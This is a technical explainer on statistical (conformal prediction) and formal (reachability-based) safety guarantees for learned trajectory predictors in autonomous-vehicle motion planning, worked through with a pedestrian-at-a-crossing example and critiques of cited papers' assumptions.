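# Statistical and formal safety guarantees for learned predictors in autonomous vehicle motion planning

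## What does a learned predictor do in a motion planner, and what could be guaranteed about it?

An autonomous vehicle's motion planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. To do this, it needs forecasts of where pedestrians, cyclists and other cars will be. These usually come from a learned predictor, a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The predictor can be very accurate on average and still give no warning when a forecast is badly wrong. Researchers have tried to make up for this in two ways. Some measure the predictor's errors on recorded trajectories and derive a probability that the vehicle stays safe. Others prove mathematically that a plan is safe whatever the other road users do, within stated limits on how they can move.

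### One planning cycle

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and positioning sensors collect raw data. A localisation module locates the vehicle on its map, and a perception module detects nearby objects and estimates their positions and velocities. The prediction module forecasts their motion over several seconds. The planning module uses these forecasts to compute a trajectory for the vehicle, and the control layer turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

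The predictor's input is a short history of where each road user has been, and its output is a list of future positions. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses about the simplest version. At time t, its network receives the observed states of all road users up to t and returns one forecast state per road user for each later time step. The network forecasts one step ahead, then treats that forecast as an observation when forecasting the next step, so an early error affects every later forecast. Richer predictors also take the lane map as input and return several alternative futures. In the experiments in *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025), the planner received six possible 15-step trajectories for each road user.

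A planner can use such forecasts through model predictive control (MPC), which plans by repeated optimisation over a short horizon. In the version that Lindemann and colleagues use, each cycle begins by sensing the state of the car and of everyone near it and calling the predictor. The planner then searches for the lowest-cost sequence of accelerations and steering angles, where the cost can penalise, for instance, distance from the goal. The sequence has to respect a model of how the car moves and the limits of its controls, and it has to keep the car clear of the forecast positions by some margin. The car carries out only the first step, then the planner discards the rest and repeats the cycle. The method replans this often because a forecast for three seconds ahead is poor, and the planner will have replaced it several times by the time it matters.

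### The safety specification, and a car at a crossing

Nobody can prove that a car is "safe" until somebody has written down what that means. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, lists meanings that run from "never drives above the speed limit" to the avoidance of harm in general, and only the more concrete ones lend themselves to proof. For motion planning the usual choice is a constraint on positions. Write x for the state of the car and Y for the states of all the other road users. The safety specification is a function c that is zero or positive when the situation is acceptable and negative when it is not, together with the demand that

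c(x, Y) ≥ 0 at every time step of the drive.

For one pedestrian at position y and a required clearance of half a metre, Lindemann and colleagues give the example c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ − 0.5, the distance between the two less 0.5 m. With several pedestrians c takes the distance to the nearest. (The formula treats car and pedestrian as points. For a real car, x had better be the point of the bodywork closest to the pedestrian.)

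In this example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with its front bumper 30 m before a crossing. One pedestrian stands near the kerb, 4 m to the side of the car's path. Each plan covers the next 3 seconds in six half-second steps, and the planner runs at 2 Hz, so it replaces each plan after the first step. The required clearance is 0.5 m.

If the car holds its speed, it reaches the crossing at the last step of the first plan, where the forecast is least reliable. To stop half a metre short, it would have to brake at about 1.7 m/s² from the start, which passengers would hardly notice. If it waits two seconds, the same stop takes a little over 5 m/s², and after two and a half seconds it takes more than 11 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot deliver even on a dry road. Replanning therefore helps only if new information arrives early enough for the car to stop. The specification also has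 a gap if the planner checks a constraint only at the steps. At 10 m/s the car covers 5 m between steps, and it could violate the constraint there unless the clearance includes an allowance for this movement.

### Two forms of guarantee

In the probabilistic form the promise concerns encounters in bulk. With a failure probability δ that the designer chooses,

P( c(x, Y) ≥ 0 at every step ) ≥ 1 − δ.

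With δ = 0.05, the value Lindemann and colleagues use in their experiments, the car keeps the required clearance from beginning to end in at least 95% of random encounters. A failure need not be a collision, since a clearance of 40 cm also counts as one. The guarantee limits the failure rate over all encounters, but not the rate among encounters in which the pedestrian steps out. Suppose that nine in ten pedestrians at this crossing wait for the car. A planner that never braked for any of them would satisfy the guarantee at δ = 0.1, because at most one encounter in ten would fail.

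The worst-case form replaces the probability with a set of behaviours and requires c(x, Y) ≥ 0 at every step for every behaviour in the set. For example, if the set contains every movement at up to 2 m/s in any direction, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 m of her starting point after 3 seconds. This region, called her reachable set at that time, includes the car's lane, so the plan that holds its speed cannot be proved safe, however rarely people step out. The car has to slow down, or at least remain able to stop.

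*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), distinguishes checking all possible behaviours of a system from checking a 1 − δ fraction of them, and presents the second as a response to the computational cost of the first. The workshop report similarly describes worst-case guarantees as strong but hard to obtain for large systems, and probabilistic ones as more feasible but able to miss rare events. Workshop participants also worried that exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it became less safe. For example, a car that brakes for everyone on the pavement could be hit from behind.

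Each form of guarantee is conditional. The probabilistic guarantee holds if the recorded encounters are representative of those the car will meet. Lindemann and colleagues explicitly assume that the recorded trajectories and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the car's actions do not change that distribution. The second assumption is false in general, because pedestrians react to the car, for example by hesitating at a kerb when it does not slow down. They claim only that the assumption holds approximately when the car drives conservatively. The worst-case guarantee holds if what happens lies inside the set of behaviours assumed in the proof. If that set allows only speeds below 4 m/s and a child runs at 4 m/s, the proof is still correct but does not apply.

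A single observation can refute the premise about the set. If the car's sensors measure 4 m/s, the software can immediately detect that the proof no longer applies. Refuting the premise about the data takes many encounters, because a pedestrian who steps out may be one of the permitted failures or the first sign that people in this town behave differently from those in the recordings (a distribution shift).

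Developers make both premises less likely to fail by limiting where the vehicle drives. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the robotaxi company Waymo opened in Austin with a service area inside a fixed boundary and enlarged it as operating data confirmed the system's performance in local traffic. A guarantee based on data recorded at crossings in one such area applies only to that area, as does an assumed maximum pedestrian speed chosen for its streets.

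### The predictor, the plan and the vehicle

A guarantee for one part of this system does not necessarily cover the rest, though it is easy to quote it as if it did. At the crossing, a guarantee for the predictor might be that the pedestrian stays within 1 m of her forecast position at all six steps in 95% of encounters. This guarantee does not cover what the car does, so it would still hold if the planner ignored the forecast and drove straight on.

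A guarantee for the plan connects the two by ensuring that the car's planned positions stay at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian, either with probability 1 − δ or for every movement in the set. One way to get this guarantee is to bound the predictor's error and have the planner keep that much extra distance from each forecast position. For the probabilistic form, the bound can come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that computes it from recorded errors. The guarantee for the plan also depends on further conditions. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem for the replanning car assumes that the optimiser finds an admissible plan in every cycle, that the car moves as its model predicts, and that the software knows the true positions of all road users up to the present.

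A guarantee for the whole vehicle in traffic would have to cover more than forecast errors. A pedestrian hidden by a parked van is missing from Y, so no margin around the forecasts of other people protects her. The guarantee would also have to account for delayed braking, wet roads and drivers who react to the car. Lindemann and colleagues tested their planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, at an intersection with four pedestrians, planning at 2 Hz with a horizon of five seconds. Because the simulated car did not move quite as their simplified model did, they added slack variables to the safety constraint so that the optimiser would always return a plan. These variables let a plan fall short of the required margin when no better plan is available. This is sensible engineering, but it means the planner they tested was no longer strictly the one in the theorem.

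### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually compare predictors by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between forecast and true positions over all time steps. In the crossing example, nine pedestrians in ten wait; suppose the tenth sets off at once at 1.4 m/s. A predictor that always forecasts waiting makes no error in the first nine cases. In the tenth, its error grows from 0.7 m at the first step to 4.2 m at the sixth, with a mean of 2.45 m. Its average error over all ten encounters is about 0.25 m, half the required clearance. Yet in the one encounter where the forecast matters, a car that relied on it to the end would arrive with the pedestrian directly in front of it. A low average does not limit the error in an individual encounter. ADE also gives the same weight to errors about a pedestrian walking away behind the car as to errors about one walking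 into its path.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight predictors to two different planners in a simulator whose traffic responds to the car, and scored the driving on safety, comfort and efficiency together. They found no significant correlation between a predictor's ADE on a fixed dataset and the quality of the driving. With one of the planners, larger errors even went with better driving, a trend they dismiss as having no realistic basis. A missing correlation among only eight predictors would prove little by itself, but the correlation became strong when they measured the same kind of error while each predictor was informing the planner's choices. They explain that a different predictor makes the car drive differently, other road users respond to that, and the predictor then faces traffic that the dataset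 never contained. They estimate that this effect accounts for 77% of the discrepancy with one planner and 70% with the other.

Computation speed also mattered, and prediction error measured on a stored dataset does not capture its effect. When the more elaborate of the two planners had to keep up with the simulation in real time, a predictor that assumes everyone continues at constant velocity, which takes a millisecond to compute, scored 0.753 out of 1. LaneGCN, a neural network that reads the lane map and takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.637.

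Da and colleagues repeated the comparison on 9,059 scenarios from recorded traffic, with three neural predictors and one planner. Lower ADE went with somewhat worse driving overall (correlations between −0.34 and −0.40), and ADE's correlation with collisions was close to zero, at most 0.12 in size. Differences between scenarios could produce the negative correlation without any fault of the predictor, because slow, dense traffic is easy to forecast but tedious to drive through. The paper's proposed alternative to ADE, which rewards a spread of forecasts in critical scenes, has correlations of only 0.18 to 0.27 with overall driving quality. For a guarantee, the near-zero correlation with collisions matters most, and it gives no reason to infer safety from average errors.

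### When prediction and planning share one network

Some newer systems have no separate predictor to which a guarantee could apply. An end-to-end system is a single network trained to turn sensor data into driving commands. Tesla adopted this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its driver-assistance software. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledges that the older modular design was much easier to debug, but says the company found it very hard to codify human values in that design. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that some end-to-end networks omit the forecasting step, while others learn to forecast as a side task.

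If an end-to-end network produces no forecast, a verifier has no prediction error to measure on recorded data and nowhere in the planner's optimisation to add a margin for that error. A forecast produced as a side task is of limited help, because the network's driving need not be consistent with it. The verifier can still check the planned trajectory against the traffic, provided that the network outputs one instead of going straight to steering angles. Comparing the trajectory with a human driver's is no substitute for this check. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that, in simulated drives by one end-to-end model, plans from episodes with a collision were closer to the human path (median distance 1.2 m) than plans from completed episodes (2.0 m).

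Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model, trained end to end, that both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. The model also produces explicit objects and road elements, so that other software can check the model's output during the drive. A separate onboard layer then tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That is the right place for a check, because the check doesn't require knowing how the network arrived at the trajectory. But Waymo calls the layer "AI-based", and neither account gives figures for how often it intervenes or what it misses.

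## How do recorded prediction errors yield a probability that a plan is safe?

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin with a chosen failure probability. The usual variant, split conformal prediction, sets part of the recorded data aside as a calibration set. The developer runs the finished predictor on those recordings, measures how wrong each forecast was, and takes one of the larger errors as the margin. The predictor can be any neural network, and its errors can follow any distribution, but the guarantee requires the next encounter to resemble the recorded ones in a precise sense.

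### Ranking the errors

Suppose a developer has recorded n encounters at the crossing. For each one, the developer computes a nonconformity score R. For now this is simply the distance between where the predictor placed the pedestrian three seconds ahead and where she really was. The developer then sorts the scores and picks the k-th smallest, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call that score C. For the score R₀ of a new encounter,

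P( R₀ ≤ C ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This follows from sorting the new score together with the n calibration scores, from smallest to largest. Exchangeability means that reordering the n + 1 scores does not change their joint distribution, so if there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It is no larger than C exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than it, which means that it takes one of the first k places. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ by the choice of k. Ties can only raise the probability that the new score is no larger than C.

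This argument does not require a good predictor. A poor predictor has large scores, so its C is large. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues also gives an upper limit on the coverage, 1 − δ + 1/(n + 1), when the scores vary continuously, so C is not needlessly large. With n = 999 and δ = 0.05, k is exactly 950, so C is the 50th-largest of the 999 errors.

With too few recorded encounters, k equals n + 1. There are only n scores, so the prediction region has to be infinitely large. A finite region needs n ≥ 1/δ − 1, which is 19 encounters for δ = 0.05 and 999,999 for δ = one in a million. Road safety needs failure rates far below 5%, so the number of encounters required is a practical constraint.

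### Six time steps at once

The car could hit the pedestrian at any of the six steps in its plan, so every step needs a region. Lindemann and colleagues' planner uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. They divide δ by the number of steps and calibrate each step separately. At the crossing, each step gets a failure probability of 0.05/6, about 0.0083, and k rises from 950 to 992, so the margin at each step is the eighth-largest error recorded for that step.

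This is more conservative than necessary, because the same encounters tend to go wrong at several steps. When a pedestrian unexpectedly sets off, the predictor misplaces her at the third step and by more at the fourth, fifth and sixth. Seven calibration runs exceed the limit at each of the six steps. If they were different runs each time, 42 of the 999 would fail at some step, but if they are the same seven, only 7 fail. In that case, a designer who asked for 95% gets limits wide enough for more than 99%.

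The alternative is to give each run a single score, its largest error over the six steps, and rank these scores. Then k is 950 again. Suppose the 950th score is 1.2 m. With probability at least 95%, the pedestrian stays within 1.2 m of her forecast position at all six steps. This radius cannot exceed the largest of the six radii from the union bound, because at least 957 calibration runs stay inside all six. But it can be larger than the smallest of them. The radius is 1.2 m even half a second ahead, when the forecast is rarely off by more than a few centimetres.

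The developer can fix this by normalising the errors, which means dividing each step's error by a scale typical of that step before taking the maximum. If the scales rise from 0.2 m at the first step to 1.2 m at the sixth, and the 950th normalised score is 1.1, the regions grow from 0.22 m to 1.32 m. The scales have to come from data outside the calibration set, or the new score is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) uses the largest error in the training data as the scale. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) instead adopts a method by Cleaveland and colleagues that optimises the weight on each step's error to make the regions tighter.

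Stamouli and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated pedestrians, with δ = 0.1 and 610 calibration runs. Of 1,000 test runs, 973 stayed inside the regions from the single score and 984 stayed inside those from the union bound, where 900 would have been enough. They correctly conclude that the single score gives tighter regions, but its 97.3% coverage is higher than expected. Coverage above 90% is normal for the union bound, whereas the single score's expected coverage should not exceed 90.2%, and random variation in the 610 calibration runs shifts it by only about one percentage point. The test runs may have been easier than the calibration runs, or the count may have covered fewer regions than the theorem does.

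The union bound allows the steps to take unequal shares of δ, which Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*. At the crossing, a designer could allow 0.005 at each of the first four steps and 0.015 at each of the last two, which still adds up to 0.05. For the last two steps, where the errors are largest, k then falls from 992 to 985.

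### From the region to the plan

A region around a forecast says nothing yet about the car. Lindemann and colleagues make the connection by tightening the safety specification in the optimisation. At time t, the planned position x for a later time τ has to satisfy

c(x, Ŷ) ≥ L · C,

where Ŷ is the forecast made at t for the other road users at τ, and C is the calibrated error for that pair of times. L is the Lipschitz constant of c, the most that c can change when the road users' positions change by one metre. For a clearance constraint L = 1, since moving a pedestrian by a metre changes her distance from the car by at most a metre. If she is within C of her forecast position, then putting her true position Y in place of Ŷ lowers c by at most L · C. So c(x, Y) is at least L · C − L · C = 0, and the specification holds.

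At the crossing, the plan must stay at least 1.7 m from every forecast position, which is the required clearance of 0.5 m plus the calibrated error of 1.2 m. The car therefore slows for a pedestrian forecast to stand 1.5 m from its path, but not for one forecast to remain 4 m away.

Calibration also widens the margin for the predictor that always forecasts waiting, even though its average error is only 0.25 m. In one encounter in ten its largest error is 4.2 m, so the 950th of 999 scores is almost certainly 4.2 m. The margin becomes 4.7 m, and the car has to slow for everyone at the kerb. But if only two pedestrians in a hundred stepped out, the 950th score would be close to zero, and calibration would add almost nothing to the required clearance.

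The paper proves two theorems with this constraint. In the open-loop version, the car plans once at the start and carries out the whole plan without making new observations. The guarantee follows directly from the regions calculated at time zero. These regions are large for distant steps, so the plan is cautious, and a feasible plan may not exist.

In the closed-loop version, the car replans at every step and executes only the first step of each plan. The proof therefore uses only the regions for one step ahead, with δ divided over all the steps of the drive. The planner uses the regions for later steps to keep the car from driving into a position from which it has no admissible next move.

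### When no admissible plan exists

The closed-loop theorem assumes that such a position never arises, because it requires the optimisation to have a solution in every cycle. This assumes away much of the difficulty of driving. If a new forecast puts the pedestrian in the lane when the car is 4 m away at 10 m/s, the car cannot brake in time, and there may be no other way to avoid her. The theorem then does not apply, even if the prediction region contains her. If this happened in 3% of encounters, the total failure probability could be as high as 5% + 3% = 8%, and calibrating the forecasts does not estimate that 3%. Lindemann and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable as long as road users' positions do not change much from one step to the next.

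Stamouli and colleagues remove part of the assumption by showing that if the optimisation has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step. Their planner keeps its old forecasts, so after two cycles it has two regions for where the pedestrian will be at a given moment. With probability 1 − δ, all such regions are correct at once. The pedestrian is then in both regions, so a planned position is acceptable if it keeps clear of at least one of them. New forecasts can therefore only shrink the forbidden area, and the remainder of the last plan stays admissible. This requires the regions to hold jointly for every pair of forecast time and target time, which is 210 pairs in a run of 20 steps. In one simulated run, the planner of Lindemann and colleagues accepted the robot's target position at the start but rejected it at step 2, which left it with no admissible plan. The new planner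 reached the target.

This rule needs an addition before it is used in a real vehicle. If the pedestrian turns round, the early and late regions for her position may lie far apart. Every point on the road is then outside at least one of them, so the constraint no longer keeps the car away from her. The theorem allows this because two regions that do not overlap cannot both contain her position, so the encounter already counts among the failures. The vehicle's software should treat a lack of overlap as a reason to brake.

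The proof also requires a drive with a fixed end. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) has a similar result for vehicles with linear dynamics, which also requires the problem to have a solution at the start. For a car that keeps driving, *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) bounds the probability of any failure over a given number of planning cycles, and the bound grows with that number. According to the paper, one way to stop this growth is to add a backup controller with a worst-case guarantee, meaning that it is safe for every disturbance within a hard limit.

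*CoCoNav* (2026), a planner for robots in crowds, checks each plan against the current regions before executing it. If the plan fails, the planner applies the same check to a library of fallback actions and to emergency braking. This is closer to what a vehicle needs, although the fallbacks could all fail the check too.

### The recordings and the two experiments

The rank argument also assumes that the 999 recordings come from separate encounters. If a developer cuts ten overlapping clips from the video of each of 100 pedestrians, one pedestrian who is hard to forecast contributes ten large errors together, and the argument fails. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) avoids this by drawing one state at random from each recorded run and discarding the rest.

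When several pedestrians are present, Lindemann and colleagues suggest using the largest prediction error among them as the score, so that one region size covers everyone. But their setup fixes the number of people, so recordings of three pedestrians are of little use for a crossing with thirty. They also assume that the car does not affect how people walk. Robust versions of conformal prediction can handle small changes from the recorded distribution, but it is harder to account for a car that changes how pedestrians behave.

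Lindemann and colleagues ran their first experiment in ORCA, a simulator of people avoiding one another. A robot had to pass three pedestrians in 20 steps of an eighth of a second. With 2,000 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the union bound makes the margin at each step the fifth-largest error. Of 500 test runs, 498 (99.6%) stayed inside the regions at every step, against a target of 95%. This excess is expected, because the union bound tends to make the regions larger than necessary. Replanning recovered some of the lost efficiency, reducing the average value of a cost function that penalised high speeds to 367, compared with 414 for a single plan made at the start.

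The second experiment, at the intersection in CARLA, had 1,500 calibration runs. Each drive lasted 30 seconds, or 60 planning steps, but δ = 0.05 was divided by only 30 because there were too few recordings. This made the margin the second-largest recorded error instead of the largest, which dividing by 60 would have given. The union bound over all 60 steps therefore allows a failure probability of up to 10%.

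Besides adding slack variables, which let a plan fall short of the margin, they made another change that the theorem does not cover. For forecasts a given number of steps ahead, the region sizes were similar at different times in the drive, and they used the smallest size throughout. The theorem would still have applied if they had used the largest.

The car violated the safety constraint in 1 of 100 test runs. Lindemann and colleagues say this confirms the theorem, which they take to mean that at most 5 runs in 100 should fail. But the theorem limits the probability of failure, so a planner with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would satisfy it and still fail more than five times in about 38% of such tests. The test also does not quite exclude a failure rate above 5%, because the exact 95% confidence interval for 1 failure in 100 extends to 5.4%.

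It is decent evidence that this modified planner works in this simulator, but it is a weak test of the theorem's assumptions because the pedestrians followed trajectories collected beforehand and could not react to the car.

### Calibrating the car, or the whole drive

Developers can apply the same ranking to errors other than the pedestrian's position. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates the difference between the trajectory that a planner's simplified model computes and the one the vehicle follows, then tightens the constraints by that amount. The same kind of mismatch led to the slack variables in CARLA, and a calibrated margin handles it better than letting plans violate the constraints.

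As long as pedestrians ignore the car, one region for a pedestrian is valid for every plan at once, so the planner can compare thousands of plans without weakening the guarantee. Errors in the car's own predicted motion are harder to handle because they depend on which plan the car follows. If one plan in twenty looks safe only because the model is wrong about it, an optimiser searching for the quickest plan that looks safe may well pick such plans much more often than one time in twenty.

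Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *JEPA-Shield* that the guarantee for their camera-based parking system does not hold for all candidate plans together. Applying it to the plan the search selects requires assuming that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs. The guarantee also applies only when the obstacles are stationary and the vehicle does not replan. They observed no violations in 288 simulated parking trials, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.3%. On the tractor-trailer task, the version without the safety check violated a constraint in 34.4% of trials.

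In Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea's *SafePath* (2025), the calibrated region is a set of plans. One language model proposes several paths, another chooses among them as in a multiple-choice question, and calibration determines how many paths to keep so that the set contains a safe one with probability 1 − δ. The paper reports up to 70% fewer collisions than other planners. Its theorem also states that the path the car finally takes is safe with probability 1 − δ. Besides calibration, this requires that the driving data contain only safe paths and that, whenever the car chooses among several similar paths, all of them be equally safe. The second assumption can fail at a crossing, where two paths half a metre apart may be similar by most measures but only one may miss the pedestrian.

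In the last stage of their method, Tabbara and colleagues calibrate the outcome directly instead of the intermediate errors. They fix the complete controller, run it from fresh starting points, and record the smallest safety margin in each run. At the crossing, a developer could run the finished planner 999 times and record its closest distance to the pedestrian in each run. With probability at least 95%, a new run will stay at least as far from the pedestrian as the 50th-smallest of those distances.

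This requires no Lipschitz constant and no assumption that the optimiser always succeeds, because the results already include every braking delay and failed optimisation. However, the developer learns the clearance only after the runs. If it is only 0.3 m, the developer has to change the planner and do a new set of runs.

### What the probability averages over

In the guarantee P( R₀ ≤ C ) ≥ 1 − δ, both the new encounter and the calibration set are random. Coverage of 95% is therefore an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have recorded. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. A fleet of cars uses one calibration set for millions of encounters, so its operator cares about the coverage that this one set provides.

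The exact coverage from a given calibration set is unknown, but for continuous scores it follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With n = 999 and k = 950, this is Beta(950, 50), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Nearly half of calibration sets give coverage slightly below 95%, and very few give less than 93%. With the minimum of 19 recordings, the average is still 95%, but more than one set in eight gives coverage below 90%.

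The survey by Lindemann and colleagues reports a simulated navigation task with δ = 0.05, repeated 500 times with a fresh calibration set each time. Average coverage was 96.3% with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Coverage varied less between individual sets as the sets grew.

A developer can ask for a stronger promise: except with a small probability η of drawing an unlucky calibration set, the coverage from this set is at least 1 − δ. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls this a calibration-conditional certificate. The simplest way to get one is to run the same procedure at a higher confidence level,

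1 − δ + √( ln(1/η) / 2n ).

For n = 999 and δ = η = 0.05, the correction is 0.039 and k rises from 950 to 989, so the margin is the 11th-largest error instead of the 50th-largest. Much of this increase comes from the crude inequality behind the square-root formula. A sharper formula in the survey gives k = 974, and using the Beta distribution directly gives k = 961. The minimum number of recordings also rises, from 19 to 59 with the Beta calculation or to about 640 with the square-root formula.

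The few extra ranks seem worthwhile for a deployed vehicle. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) points out that the planner of Lindemann and colleagues has only the marginal guarantee, and uses a calibration-conditional guarantee for its own reachable sets. According to the survey, developers can upgrade all the methods it presents in the same way.

### Children, darkness and other special cases

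A calibration-conditional guarantee is still an average over encounters, and none of the theorems so far rules out much lower coverage for a small group of pedestrians. Suppose that 50 encounters in 1,000 involve a child, and that the prediction regions miss 30 of those children and 20 of the 950 other pedestrians. Overall coverage is 95%, which satisfies a 95% guarantee, but coverage is 40% for children and 97.9% for everyone else. Coverage could be just as low at night for a car that drives mostly by day and meets one pedestrian in twenty at night.

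Ideally, coverage would be 95% in each individual situation, given the light, the road and everything else the car can sense about the person. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) restates the known result that no method can provide this from a finite calibration set without assumptions about the distribution, because a situation described in enough detail never occurs twice. Two cities could be identical except in encounters almost exactly like the present one, where pedestrians wait in one city and run in the other. A set of 999 recordings will almost surely contain no such encounter, so it cannot show which city the car is in. A method that guaranteed 95% coverage here in any city would therefore need a region large enough for waiting, running and any other behaviour someone might imagine.

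This impossibility does not apply when the situations fall into a few groups. The developer can calibrate separately for children and adults, by day and by night, and each group then has its own 95% guarantee. However, a group with few recordings has a less reliable margin. If 50 of the 999 recordings show children, the margin for children is the second-largest of 50 errors, which depends heavily on chance. The car must also recognise at the time that the person is a child, and the guarantee does not cover errors in that classification.

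The survey also describes locally adaptive conformal prediction, which varies the margin with the situation. A second network estimates how large the error is likely to be, and the score is the true error divided by that estimate. If the 950th score is 1.4, an adult in daylight with an estimated error of 0.5 m gets a region of 0.7 m, and a running child with an estimated error of 1.5 m gets one of 2.1 m. Good estimates make coverage considerably more even across situations. The overall 95% coverage holds even if the estimates are bad, but coverage for children may then be no better than with a fixed margin.

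The overall failure rate also limits how unevenly failures can be distributed across situations. If 5% of all encounters fail, at most 10% of encounters can occur in situations where the failure rate is 50% or more, because a larger share would push the total above 5%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* derives more refined bounds on coverage given the input, for any predictor. Such bounds do not identify which situations have the high failure rates.

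This matters for planners that choose their confidence level during a drive. Liang and colleagues tune it automatically to the value that keeps a path feasible, which may be 99% at an empty crossing and 80% in a dense crowd, where a path exists only with smaller margins. But that 80% is the share of all calibration runs whose errors were within the margin, and most of those runs may have been in easier traffic. Forecasts also tend to be worst in crowds, so the true coverage there could be well below 80%.

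## What does formal verification of a motion plan prove?

Formal verification gives a worst-case guarantee by proving that a plan stays clear of other road users however they move within stated limits, such as a pedestrian's top speed or a car's hardest braking. The proof does not use the learned predictor's forecasts, so the neural network does not need to be verified. If a bad forecast leads the planner to propose an unsafe plan, the check rejects it.

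### Computing where a road user could be

The check relies on reachability analysis, which computes every state that a road user could be in at a given time. Pek, Koschi and Althoff (2019), in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe each road user by a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u). Here x is the state, for instance position and velocity, and u is the input, for instance acceleration. The analysis also needs a set X₀ of possible present states, which allows for measurement error, and a set U of inputs that the road user could choose. The reachable set at time t is then

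R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, ẋ = f(x, u), and u stays in U from 0 to t }.

From this set the software derives the occupancy set, which is all the ground that the road user's body could cover at time t.

At the crossing, the pedestrian moves at no more than 2 m/s, so after 3 seconds she must be within a disc of radius 6 m, or 6.2 m if the sensors locate her only to within 0.2 m. For a car that steers and brakes, the exact region it could reach is hard to compute, so the software computes a simpler shape that is certain to contain that region. This over-approximation can make the check reject a safe plan, but never accept an unsafe one.

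The software can also compute an occupancy set for a whole time interval, which accounts for movement between time steps. For the interval from 2.5 to 3 seconds, the set contains all the ground the pedestrian could occupy at any moment in that half-second.

A plan of length T passes if

O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to T,

where O_others is the combined occupancy of all other road users. O_car is a set too, because sensor noise, disturbances and the imperfect tracking of the controller make the car deviate from its plan.

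At the crossing, the plan that holds 10 m/s fails this check because the pedestrian could be within half a metre of the car's path after 1.75 seconds. The gentle stop at 1.7 m/s² also fails because it takes almost six seconds, and she could reach the car while it is still moving. The car has to brake at about 2.3 m/s² from the start to stop before she can get within half a metre of it, and it then stops more than 8 m before the crossing. She could still walk up to the stationary car, which no plan can prevent. A common solution is to require only that the car be stationary if contact occurs, a property known as passive safety.

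The calibrated region for the same pedestrian had a radius of 1.2 m, so the 6 m disc has 25 times its area. The disc contains her in every encounter in which she never exceeds 2 m/s, whereas the calibrated region may miss her in 5% of encounters.

### A way out for every plan

Reachable sets keep growing over time, so in traffic a ten-second plan will intersect one almost anywhere. Pek and colleagues therefore verify only the first part of the planner's trajectory, together with a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from it and brings the car to a safe state by braking or swerving.

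In each planning cycle, their software computes the occupancy sets of all the road users it has detected, plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids them, and checks the combined trajectory. If the check succeeds, the car follows the first part while the software works on the next cycle. If no combination passes, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle, which is still safe because the earlier check allowed for everything the other road users could have done since.

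If the fail-safe manoeuvre at the crossing is braking at 8 m/s², the plan checked in each cycle has the car hold 10 m/s for another half-second and then take 1.25 seconds to stop. The pedestrian can walk 3.5 m in those 1.75 seconds. She stands 4 m from the car's path, so she cannot come closer than the required half-metre while the car is moving, and the check passes. In the next cycle the software measures her position again. If she is still at the kerb, the new set starts from there and the check passes again. The car can therefore drive past a waiting pedestrian without braking, although no proof at the outset could have covered the whole drive past her.

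The software uses binary search to find the latest point at which the fail-safe trajectory can branch off. It then solves one convex optimisation problem for motion along the lane and another for motion across it. Efficient solvers exist for both. The cost function penalises hard acceleration and jerk, so that passengers feel less of the manoeuvre if the danger passes and the car returns to its original plan.

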